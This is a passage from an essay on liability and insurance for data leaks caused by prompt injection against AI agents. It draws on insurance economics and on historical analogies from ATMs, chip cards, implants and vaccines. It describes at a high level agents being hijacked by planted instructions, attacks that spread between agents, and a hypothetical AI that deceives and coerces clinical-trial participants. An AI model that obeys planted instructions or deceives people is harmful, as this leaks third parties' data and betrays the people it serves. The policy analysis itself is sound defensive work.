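Prompt injection often leaks data, which makes cyber insurance more important. Cyber policies normally cover data breaches, and a leak through a hijacked agent has the same result. But insurers define a "cyber event" in different ways. An insurer might argue that nobody broke in, because the agent used access the deployer had given it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout's December 2025 article, notes that courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, and that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far.

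| Type of policy | What it mainly covers | Would it cover a leak caused by prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury and property damage | Unlikely, especially with an AI exclusion |
| Cyber | Data breaches and the cost of responding | Probably for the deployer, depending on the wording; rarely for a developer that is sued |
| Technology errors and omissions | Mistakes in technology products and services | Possibly, if a customer sues the developer for negligence |
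| Dedicated AI policy | False output, leaked data, copyright claims and similar failures | Often, unless it excludes failures of the underlying model |

A deployer may already be insured against prompt injection without paying extra or having the risk inspected, and this kind of insurance weakens its incentive to take care.

Dedicated AI policies could do better. They cover losses of up to $50m but are expensive and hard to get. Some insurers instead add AI cover to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents regularly and base their prices on the results. AIUC-1, a standard published by Trout's employer, already requires products to pass tests every quarter.

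Insurers could make cover conditional on the "rule of two", which would be easy to check. It allows an agent to do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, see private data, and either communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The attack on Salesforce's agent needed all three.

Trout and colleagues also propose discounts for restrictive designs such as CaMeL, which in the tests described earlier stopped almost every attack but completed 58% fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Suppose CaMeL reduces an agent's value by the same percentage and its premium almost to zero. An agent worth $300,000 a year would lose $174,000 of that value, more than the $120,000 cost of ordinary limits and their premium, so its deployer would choose the ordinary limits. An agent worth $150,000 would lose $87,000, so its deployer would choose CaMeL. Premiums that track risk could therefore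 lead deployers to adopt restrictive designs where usefulness matters least, without a regulator having to identify those cases.

### One attack and a hundred claims

An insurer can cover large losses cheaply if its customers' accidents are independent. The 100 deployers would then have an average of two accidents a year, and more than six in only about one year in 250. An insurer with $60m could therefore pay all claims in almost every year.

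But if all 100 deployers run the same model, one new attack may work on all of them. Suppose accidents happen only this way. Each deployer still has a 2% chance of an accident, and the average harm is still $20m a year. In 49 years out of 50 nothing happens, and in the other year there is $1bn of harm. An insurer with $60m could pay victims six cents on the dollar.

The insurer has to pay investors to keep money available for such a year. If it pays them 5% of that money each year, the premiums are very different.

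| | Independent accidents | One attack hits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Money the insurer needs | $60m | $1bn |
| Average claims per deployer | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of keeping the money available, per deployer | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| Yearly premium per deployer | $230,000 | $700,000 |

If the developer's programme halved the chance of such an attack, the premium would fall only to $600,000, because the insurer would still need $1bn. Splitting the deployers evenly between two unrelated models would cut the premium more, to $450,000, because both models would fail in the same year only once in 2,500 years and the insurer could hold $500m. The insurer would therefore have a reason to offer discounts to deployers that used a less common model, even one that was no safer.

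Real attacks fall between these extremes. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, but deployers set up their agents differently, and developers can block an attack once they know about it. Researchers have built prompt injections that spread from agent to agent, though Trout and colleagues found none that had caused a major loss. Cyber insurers have also survived widespread attacks. The NotPetya malware caused about $3bn of insured losses in 2017, yet claims took up only 32.4% of the industry's cyber premiums that year, partly because of exclusions and low limits for catastrophes.

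AI insurers are using the same methods. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies for deployers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, since these could affect thousands of customers at once. A broad reading of this exclusion would remove cover for prompt injection, because the weakness is in the model. The exclusion would also be hard to apply. An investigator could run the same text through the model without the deployer's software, but the web page that carried the attack may have changed or disappeared. Even with perfect records, a hijacking usually happens both because the model followed the planted instruction and because the deployer gave it access to something worth stealing.

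### When insurers reduce losses

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares industries to find out when insurance reduces harm overall, despite moral hazard. This requires a problem for insurers to correct, such as companies having too few assets, neglecting rare disasters, or underfunding safety research because rivals would share the benefits. Insurers must also find it worthwhile to correct the problem.

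That is more likely when a few large customers could each cause an enormous loss. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100m get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to their customers, have the best record. An insurer with few competitors keeps more of the benefit of its safety work. Insurers do worse when criminals cause the losses, when technology or law changes quickly, or when claims arrive decades after the carelessness that caused them.

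The industries in the article, together with the anaesthesia example from Trout and colleagues, broadly fit this pattern.

| Risk | What insurers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Employed engineers, inspected plants and charged safer ones less | Serious incidents fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident |
| Anaesthesia | Pooled their claims records and cut premiums by 15–25% for safer practices | Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s |
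| Driving | Offered possible discounts to drivers who agreed to monitoring | Drivers who agreed became 30% safer |
| Cyber attacks | Relied on yearly questionnaires, and later on continuous scans | Insurers mostly made money, but scholars doubt that customers became much safer |
| Terrorism before 2001 | Did not price the risk separately | Insurers withdrew cover after the September 11 attacks |

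Some of these results are weak evidence for the effect of insurance itself, because nuclear regulation and medical equipment also improved over the same periods. The driving result is more convincing. Safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring, but the 30% is a further improvement after they accepted it.

The effect of insurance on pollution depends on the size of the risk. Insurance seems to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it does little to reduce small, frequent releases and sometimes makes them worse.

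According to the article, insurance for frontier AI has the most potential to strengthen safety incentives where catastrophes would harm outsiders. Developers are racing for market share, many are young companies with optimistic founders, and none has experienced a major accident. The article expects the largest developers to have enough assets to pay for harm of up to about $20bn, which is roughly the most that private insurers could cover. Above that amount, insurance could do little to make up for developers' limited assets. The article expects little improvement without government action, because ordinary policies exclude the catastrophes that matter most or cap coverage for them.

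Prompt injection meets few of the conditions for insurance to succeed. Criminals cause the losses and keep changing their methods, and the customers are thousands of deployers, most of them too small to get an insurer's close attention. A $10m leak is well below the $100m level. The main exception is an attack that hits many deployers at once, because the losses could be large enough to justify serious work by the developer's insurer.

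### Why lawyers can be a better buy than safety engineers

A liability insurer covers what its customer has to pay for harm, so it can cut its losses either by preventing accidents or by making claims harder to win. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers and their customers sometimes find it more attractive to spend money on lawyers than on prevention.

Suppose one insurer covers all 100 deployers, which have limited their agents' permissions and are liable for any harm. One accident a year remains, causing $10m of harm. The developer's $4m programme would prevent half of that harm, so the insurer would gain by paying for it. Now suppose the insurer can spend $1m on lawyers after each accident and so reduce the average payout by 60%, to $4m. Each accident then costs the insurer $5m. The programme would save it only $2.5m, so it would no longer fund the programme. Outsiders would suffer $10m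 of harm a year instead of $5m, and recover only $4m.

Clearer and stricter liability reduces this problem by giving lawyers less to argue about. If the same $1m reduced payouts by only 20%, an accident would cost the insurer $9m. The programme would then save $4.5m and would again be worth paying for.

Legal defence can also hide the causes of accidents. After a data breach, a cyber insurer typically sends an approved lawyer, known as a breach coach, who hires the technical investigators. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that companies suppress the investigators' findings because victims could use them to prove negligence. Other deployers then can't learn how the attack worked. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require a technical report before settling any large claim, and that governments make companies disclose severe incidents.

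### Should the law require developers to buy cover?

If insurance were compulsory, companies could not avoid premiums by going without cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a broad requirement with limits of around $100m would achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention over many small policies and exclude catastrophes. It favours requiring only the few leading developers to buy cover, of about $2bn or more, for specified catastrophes. They would not be allowed to use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little reason to challenge the parent's decisions.

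No one sells such cover. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6–10% of the limit each year, so $300m of cover would cost $18m to $30m a year. Probably no one would sell cover far above $500m. The article therefore proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't.

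A mutual could fund research that no single developer would pay for. But under a negligence rule, it might have a reason to slow safety progress. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with its industry, so a discovery that raised the industry's usual standard could make members that were slow to adopt it liable. The article acknowledges this danger for any insurer without competitors, which is one reason it favours strict liability.

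The main objection to compulsory cover is that insurers may not be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff base this argument on the record of cyber insurance. The article replies that insurers can refuse cover to developers that lack basic protections. Even crude premiums, based on a company's size and industry, would discourage the riskiest activity.

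Uniform premiums can also stop useful activity. Suppose the law made every deployer in the worked example buy insurance, and insurers charged them all $200,000 because they could not observe care. A deployer whose agent saved it $150,000 would switch the agent off, even though with limits it would cost only $120,000 a year in precautions and expected harm. This objection is weaker for deployers than for developers, whose care is harder to inspect. Requiring deployers to carry insurance that includes inspections would therefore do more to reduce ordinary leaks than the article's proposal, which targets catastrophes.

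### Government indemnity with risk-priced fees

Some catastrophes would cost more than any insurer could pay. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed that the government promise to cover such damage and charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on the estimated risk, so a developer would pay in advance for part of that risk, even if the catastrophe would bankrupt it.

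Experts, including the developers, would regularly estimate the risk in a survey scored by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert would give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn more. If 30% of experts call a disaster likely when the group expected only 20% to say so, those experts earn a reward. Under the method's assumptions, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest too.

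The fees could pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which adds more public money to projects with more contributors. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the result to get a project's total funding. In the earlier example, a developer responsible for a quarter of all accidents would not spend $4m on a project that saved it only $3.1m. Under this formula, four such developers could fund the project by giving $250,000 each, and the government would add the other $3m. Developers could back one another's projects just to collect public money, so Trout would add protections against collusion.

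The main objection to the scheme is that developers gain by understating the risk. For a model with a 1% chance of causing $10bn of damage, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100m. A developer that got the survey's estimate down to 0.5% would save $50m. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards for honest answers, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent. But independent experts don't see the developer's private test results, and their honest answers could still be wrong. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

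The fee might also fail to reward care. In one sample survey question, respondents estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A careful developer and a careless one that used the same amount would get the same estimate, so the fee would discourage large training runs without encouraging safer ones. The survey would have to cover each developer's precautions. Even then, a fee set at training could not reflect what thousands of deployers later allow their agents to read and do.

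## What does the record show about liability and safety investment?

Companies in other industries have responded strongly when a law or an industry rule changed who paid for harm. Some invested in safety, but others adopted only the precaution the rule named or stopped selling to risky customers. The evidence about AI is weaker. Developers made their models harder to hijack while their contracts left most of the loss with customers, which suggests they had reasons besides liability to do so.

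### Disputed cash withdrawals

In the 1980s, American and British banks ran similar cash machines under opposite rules. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes how they treated customers who denied making a withdrawal. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault, and told customers they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

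False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, and the refund rule encouraged the development of security technologies such as encryption and video. British banks left simple weaknesses in place. Some printed the full account number on receipts, so a thief who watched a customer type a PIN could pick up the receipt and copy the number onto a blank card. A sacked cash-machine technician had used the same trick in New York several years earlier. The British bank that suffered most did not stop printing the numbers until 1992, after Anderson repeated the fraud on television.

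In TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Anderson and Moore write that British banks spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud. They suggest that moral hazard may explain this, since bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless. An AI developer's safety budget may likewise be a poor measure of how safe its models are.

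Dismissing complaints also kept the banks from learning about their own failures. When disputed withdrawals happened near a customer's home, banks blamed the customer for being careless, but thefts by local bank staff also happened near customers' homes.

The comparison has weaknesses. Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks, and the two countries differed in other ways that could have affected fraud. Banks also controlled the cards, the central computers and the records, so they were the obvious party to hold liable. With AI agents, the developer and the deployer each control part of the system.

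### Making shops pay for counterfeit cards

American card networks changed their own liability rules in October 2015. Before then, the bank that issued a card generally paid when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. Under the new rule, the shop paid if the card had a chip but the shop had no terminal that could read it. The bank still paid if both sides had adopted chips or neither had. This resembles a rule that makes deployers liable only if they fail to limit their agents' permissions, because liability depends on a precaution that anyone can check, in this case whether the shop has a chip reader.

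The rule was effective at spreading the use of chips. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed reports that chip payments rose from less than 5% of in-person payments on ordinary debit cards in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa (2019) reported that between September 2015 and March 2019, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87% at shops that had completed the upgrade and by 62% at all American shops. Hayashi's figures, which cover only debit cards but continue until 2021, are much less encouraging.

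| Debit card fraud per $100 spent in person | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, networks such as Visa and Mastercard | 9.0¢ | 6.6¢ | 9.1¢ |
| Counterfeit cards, networks that traditionally use PINs | 3.2¢ | 4.4¢ | 1.7¢ |

Criminals found ways around the chip. Hayashi suggests that some put damaged chips on counterfeit cards so that terminals would read the magnetic stripe instead. Fraud with lost and stolen cards almost tripled on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100, because a chip doesn't stop a thief from using a genuine card when no PIN is needed. Fraud rates also rose for payments made without the card present, such as online purchases (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018).

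The rule moved losses from banks to shops. By 2021, shops on the Visa-type networks were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person debit fraud, and the issuing banks 4.3 cents. Petrol stations, which the rule did not cover until October 2020, could have served as a comparison, but Hayashi's figures do not show their fraud separately, so it is unclear how much fraud there would have been without the rule.

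Deployers would probably respond the same way to a rule that set specific limits on agents. Most would adopt the limits, and attackers would look for something the limits did not cover. The rule would then need regular updates, or somebody else would need a reason to keep improving security.

### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

Liability can also drive away a supplier whose product many other companies need. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began breaking up inside patients. The patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. It faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40m, or about $61,000 per lawsuit.

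DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. In a survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the implant maker could pay.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured the effect on new inventions by comparing American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. The comparison left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others.

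Further checks suggest that the loss of suppliers was an important cause. Patents by American companies fell relative to those by foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The number of implant operations did not fall noticeably, so a fall in demand is an unlikely explanation. The suppliers' own patents on plastics did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

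Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier would leave instead of raising its price. Suppose that a supplier has no production costs and that a share 1 − p of implant makers will buy its material at price p. Each sale exposes the supplier to an expected liability cost of l. Its profit is

(p − l)(1 − p)

The most profitable price is (1 + l)/2, at which a share (1 − l)/2 of implant makers buy. That share is half with no liability and a quarter when l is 0.5. Once l reaches 1, no implant maker will pay enough to cover the risk, and the supplier does better serving only its other markets.

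In 1998, Congress protected suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants and their materials were not defective. Within four or five years, implant patenting had recovered relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence that the law helped, because implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering them stronger indemnities.

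They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. Developers are large suppliers that sell one general-purpose product to many small companies, some of which could not pay for a serious accident. This is a strong objection to making developers pay whatever their deployers can't. In the worked example, a developer that charged a deployer $50,000 a year and expected to pay $100,000 a year for its accidents would have to triple the fee to earn as much as before, and might drop the customer instead.

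However, DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, while a developer can make its model much harder to hijack. Developers would also lose more by leaving the market. Implants brought plastics suppliers only about 0.005% as much revenue as their other markets, whereas selling models to businesses is central to companies such as Anthropic.

Some lost products are no loss to society. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost at least $4.1bn a year in lost benefits, without fully counting the gains from fewer failures. But implant patents fell among companies of all sizes and for inventions of both high and low value, so the suppliers' withdrawal affected more than the least useful products.

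### Paying for unavoidable vaccine injuries

Vaccines, like AI models, can cause some harm that nobody knows how to prevent. In the early 1980s, American families increasingly sued over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which they blamed for neurological injuries. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that lawsuits against three of the vaccine's makers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984. By 1986, only two companies still made the vaccine for the American market.

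Companies also left the vaccine market for reasons other than lawsuits. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026) mentions rising regulatory costs and poor returns, and notes that the number of vaccine makers had already fallen from 26 to 17 between 1967 and 1980.

Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation scheme that started in 1988. An injured person must claim from a public fund before suing the manufacturer, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and appears within a set time after the vaccination, the scheme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. According to CBS News' *Vaccine court* (2026), Americans can still bring claims under the scheme.

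*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) examines the scheme's effect on prices by comparing two vaccines that differed only in the pertussis ingredient. In 1975, a dose cost 73 cents with pertussis and 71 cents without it. By 1986, when lawsuits over the pertussis vaccine were common, the gap had grown to $14.04. After the scheme began, the price of the pertussis vaccine fell by 64%, from $21.26 in 1987 to $7.73 in 1995, while the price of the other vaccine rose slightly.

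The scheme also seems to have increased supply. Kim and colleagues estimate that makers distributed about four million more doses a year of each protected vaccine, relative to vaccines the scheme did not affect. They found no clear effect on the number of clinical trials, which they used to measure investment in new vaccines. When the public health insurer Medicare began paying for certain other vaccines, makers ran about three more trials a year for each one. These estimates are uncertain because each group had only four vaccines, but they suggest that a paying buyer can encourage research more than protection from lawsuits does.

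The effect on safety is harder to determine. Philipson and colleagues conclude that vaccines did not become less safe, but they present no data on injuries. They theorize that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required more safety work than the threat of lawsuits would have produced. If so, removing that threat would lower prices without reducing safety. A safer pertussis vaccine did replace the old one in the 1990s, but its makers might have developed it even without the scheme.

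The tax that pays for the scheme originally reflected the expected cost of injuries from each vaccine, which could have rewarded safer designs. It was $4.56 for a dose that included pertussis vaccine and 6 cents for one that didn't. Since the late 1990s, it has been 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, so a company no longer pays less tax for making a safer vaccine against the same disease.

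Courts also had to decide which injuries count as unavoidable. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2011), the US Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the 1986 law blocks every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. The dissenting justices would have allowed claims when a safer design was possible, according to *The Appellate Corner*. If the majority's rule applied to AI, a developer could avoid liability for attacks that a competitor's model would have resisted.

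A public fund could help people whose data leaks through an agent without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. But protecting developers from lawsuits in return would be riskier than protecting vaccine makers, because companies can sell most AI models without approval from an agency like the FDA. There is also a good reason to keep vaccine prices low, since vaccination protects other people too, whereas a hijacked agent often harms people who never used it.

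### How much liability encourages research?

The implant and vaccine cases both involved liability that was very large compared with what companies earned from the product. In 1993, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published a broader study of American manufacturers, comparing what companies paid for liability insurance with their research and development spending relative to sales. Higher liability costs went with more research spending at low and moderate levels of liability, but with less at very high levels. At the average level, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

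Liability makes new products more expensive to sell, but it also rewards designs that cause fewer injuries. The first effect may be stronger when liability costs are extreme. In *Liability*, Viscusi gives the example of small private aircraft, which American companies had almost stopped making by the 1990s. Victims or their families sued aircraft companies after 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents.

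The worked example can produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 100 agents is worth $120,000 a year to its deployer and the developer can charge that full amount, for a total of $12m a year. The deployers take no precautions and pay for none of the harm.

| Share of the harm the developer pays for | Developer's yearly profit without its programme | Developer's yearly profit with it | What the developer does |
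|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12m | $8m | Sells without the programme |
| 20% | $8m | $6m | Sells without the programme |
| 60% | $0 | $2m | Runs the programme |
| 100% | –$8m | –$2m | Stops selling |

The developer invests in safety under moderate liability but withdraws under full liability. Withdrawing is the right decision if the deployers take no care, because the agents are worth $12m and cost everyone a total of $14m. But if the deployers also limited their agents' permissions, the total cost would fall to $11m and the agents would be worth keeping.

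Viscusi and Moore's result is a correlation, which may arise because companies that develop riskier products spend more on both research and insurance. Viscusi and Moore also measured all product research, not only safety research. Galasso and Luo cite their earlier study of changes in state law, which found that patents for medical devices fell significantly in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Their explanation is that doctors who face more liability want devices that reduce the risk of injury, which encourages manufacturers to invent them. Deployers that paid for leaks might similarly demand safer models.

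Lawsuits may affect product launches more than research. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after lawsuits over a type of medical device, both the companies sued and others selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products, but their patenting did not slow down.

### Why developers improved their models anyway

Attack success rates fell sharply between some generations of Claude, even though Anthropic's standard terms capped what customers could recover. Fear of liability may have played some part, because third parties can still sue, but they rarely have a strong case over leaked data. Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to act. Businesses want agents that can safely read email and handle payments, and Anthropic publishes test results that show its models doing better than its competitors'.

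Differences between companies also suggest that liability is not the main explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to businesses under the same laws and with broadly similar liability caps, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was much easier to hijack than Claude Opus 5. The gap may instead reflect differences in the companies' technical skills, customers or priorities.

Reputation gives developers a reason to invest in safety only if people learn about a failure and can tell whose model was responsible. A supplier's agent might leak the medical records of someone who was never going to buy the model, and the supplier might never discover which attack worked. A developer concerned only with its reputation would therefore concentrate on published tests and on harm that its customers notice.

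If developers invest in safety mainly to protect their reputations, their models should improve more on public tests than on private ones, and more against attacks that hurt the customer than against attacks that hurt only outsiders. Comparing these improvements could help researchers tell whether reputation or liability is the stronger motive, but the difference may be hard to see because the same training can protect both groups.

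### What changed after families sued chatbot companies

OpenAI and Character.AI both introduced new safeguards soon after families sued them over the deaths of teenagers or other harm to children. The companies were also under other pressure each time.

| Lawsuit | Change that followed | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | New protections for minors and a reminder after an hour of use | Heavy press coverage |
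| Two Texas families sue Character.AI, December 2024 | A separate model for users under 18 | An investigation by Texas's attorney general |
| The Raine family sues OpenAI, August 2025 | Parental controls for ChatGPT, September 2025 | A federal inquiry into chatbots and a Senate hearing |
| More families sue Character.AI, September 2025 | A ban on open-ended chats for users under 18, November 2025 | The same federal inquiry, a new California law and a proposed federal ban |

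The timing makes it plausible that the lawsuits influenced the companies, especially when a company announced changes within days of being sued, but it doesn't establish what the company would have done otherwise. OpenAI had begun reminding ChatGPT users to take breaks about three weeks before the Raine family sued. In the same month, Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers after Reuters reported on its internal guidelines, so bad publicity may be enough to produce this kind of change.

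A company can also act before a lawsuit because it expects one, so comparing dates can miss an effect of liability. Lawsuits create bad publicity too. Even if OpenAI introduced parental controls because of the Raine case, it may have been more worried about losing users than about paying damages. Internal emails and budgets could help show why companies acted, and some may become public if the cases go to trial.

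These cases are also an imperfect guide to prompt injection, because neither company had to fix a weakness that nobody knows how to fix. Both responded with measures they already knew how to build, such as age restrictions and parental controls. Character.AI's most drastic step was to reduce its activity level by excluding minors from its main service.

### Measuring the effect on AI safety spending

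There is no well-established estimate of how liability affects what AI developers spend on safety. Tsoy's work on bargaining and De Chiara and colleagues' work on hallucinations predict how companies would respond to liability, but don't measure how they have. Even for other industries, Galasso and Luo, writing in 2019, knew of only two earlier empirical studies in economics and management that linked liability with innovation.

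Such an estimate would be difficult. Developers do not publish comparable figures for safety spending, and much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. Courts have decided few cases. A change in national law usually affects all the leading developers at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, as there was in the implant study with the makers of other medical devices.

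The EU's new product liability directive may offer a way round the last problem, because it covers destroyed personal data but not leaked data. Researchers could test whether new models become more resistant to attacks that delete personal files than to attacks that steal them. A widening gap would suggest that liability had an effect. Without a gap, liability might still have mattered, because training a model to ignore planted instructions helps against both kinds of attack.

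## Which changes would give someone a reason to reduce the residual risk?

The most promising change is a law that requires deployers to limit their agents' permissions and makes the developer pay for the harm that remains. In the worked example, this law cuts the total yearly cost to $11m, the lowest possible, even if each of the 100 deployers has only $1m.

Who pays for the remaining harm matters as well as how large it is. If outsiders bear it, the people who could drop the most harmful uses or find a safer design have no reason to do so.

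The table compares several rules. Deployers are strictly liable except where the developer is liable for everything, and each deployer has only $1m. In every case, victims can trace every leak and the developer can pay what it owes.

| Rule | Precautions taken | Total yearly cost | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only deployers are liable | None | $20m | Deployers $2m, outsiders $18m |
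| Developer is liable unless the deployer was careless | None | $20m | Deployers $2m, outsiders $18m |
| Developer is exempt if it runs its programme | Developer's programme | $14m | Deployers $1m, outsiders $9m |
| Developer is liable for everything | Developer's programme | $14m | Developer $10m |
| Developer is liable for what deployers can't pay | Developer's programme | $14m | Deployers $1m, developer $9m |
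| Law requires permission limits, and only deployers are liable | Deployers' limits | $12m | Deployers $1m, outsiders $9m |
| Law requires permission limits, and developer is liable for everything | Both | $11m | Developer $5m |

### Liability that contracts cannot remove

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make the developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes. Developers could not ask victims to waive their claims, and any contract requiring a customer to indemnify the developer would be void. Deployers would be exempt. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months.

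The leaks in the worked example cause $20m of harm a year, far below that threshold. Even a hundred such leaks in a year might not qualify, because a court might not treat leaked data as damaged property. The bill would do little about most hijackings unless legislators extended it to smaller harms.

If they did, the developer would run its $4m programme to save $10m in damages. The deployers would owe nothing and would not limit their agents, so the total would be $14m. The total would be the same if the developer had to pay only what deployers couldn't, because it would still pay $9m of each $10m accident.

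The two rules differ when deployers have more money. A deployer with $10m could pay for the whole accident, so the developer would owe nothing under the shortfall rule. It would then run its programme only if deployers paid extra for safety, which they find hard to judge. An indemnity has the same effect under strict liability, because the developer could recover the damages from any customer able to pay. Banning indemnities therefore matters most when customers can afford to honour them.

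Under either rule, the developer could bring the total down to $11m by making permission limits a condition of access. Hay and Spier note that manufacturers typically can't control how customers use a product after buying it. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers can see which tools an agent has and refuse to serve the most dangerous combinations, though it can't see everything those tools can reach.

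Excusing the developer whenever the deployer was careless would remove the incentive to reduce the residual risk when deployers are small. As explained earlier, small deployers would skip the limits and the developer would skip its programme, which brings the total back to $20m. A better rule would make the developer pay the victims first, then let it recover what it can from the careless deployer.

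The strongest objection to developer liability is that suppliers may leave, as DuPont left the market for implant materials, or that only the largest will survive. With both precautions in place, the developer would owe an average of $5m a year. But in about one year in 70 there would be three or more accidents, costing at least $30m, which could ruin a small developer. Exempting small developers would leave their victims without compensation. Insurance would be a better solution when accidents are independent, though it would be expensive for attacks that hit every customer at once.

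Another objection is that developers would withdraw models that benefit people who don't pay for them. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that this justifies sparing developers the cost of harm only if liability would eliminate more of these benefits than the harm it prevents, and if there is no better way to reward them for providing the benefits. For the free clinic described earlier, a $40,000 grant would keep its agent running, and the developer would still have a reason to make the model safer.

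*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that private insurance is a more efficient answer to unexpected losses from AI, much as people already insure themselves against medical bills. If the agents in the worked example held the records of a million people, insurance would cost each person about $20 a year before the insurer's expenses. Insurance would compensate the victims, but it would give neither the developer nor the deployers a new reason to prevent leaks, so the total loss would still be $20m a year.

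### Open models and foreign developers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it without paying the developer. The developer then has no fee to cover the cost of accidents. It also can't set conditions on use or withdraw the model.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model, or by modified versions of it, for five years after release. Extending this liability to ordinary leaks would probably end most open releases by companies with assets to lose. If 1,000 deployers ran such a model with limited permissions and each caused $100,000 of expected harm a year, the developer could expect to owe $500m over five years and would receive nothing. Researchers would also lose models they use to test defences, such as the 15 open models in the CapLite experiments.

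Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model jointly liable with the user. The host could then take the place of the missing supplier. A cloud provider charges for its service, so it could raise the price for risky agents, require limits on their permissions or run detectors. But a business that runs the model on its own computers has no host, so the only remaining options are insurance requirements and safety rules for the business itself.

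Developers might also move to countries with weaker laws. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil notes that a foreign developer would still be liable for harming people in a country with strict rules, but that victims may struggle to collect if the developer has few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but accepts elsewhere that such a treaty between the United States and China may not be feasible.

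Countries can act without a treaty. The EU's new product liability directive lets victims claim compensation from the company that imports a foreign product or from the maker's representative in the EU. A country could also require a foreign developer to prove it has insurance, or to deposit money locally, before businesses there may use its model.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability does not solve the problem of catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer. Weil proposes charging for these in advance, by adding punitive damages to the compensation for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger.

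In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn. The expected harm from that risk is $2bn, which would be split among the victims as punitive damages, so each would receive $20m on top of $100,000 in compensation.

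Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for each victim's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

N is the expected harm that the company could never pay for. C_P is the victim's own compensation, and C_T is the total payable harm that the company's conduct could be expected to cause. E_P measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of that measure across all payable injuries. If the hijacking of an agent revealed a weakness that could cause a disaster, its victim would therefore receive more than the victim of an error that revealed no such weakness.

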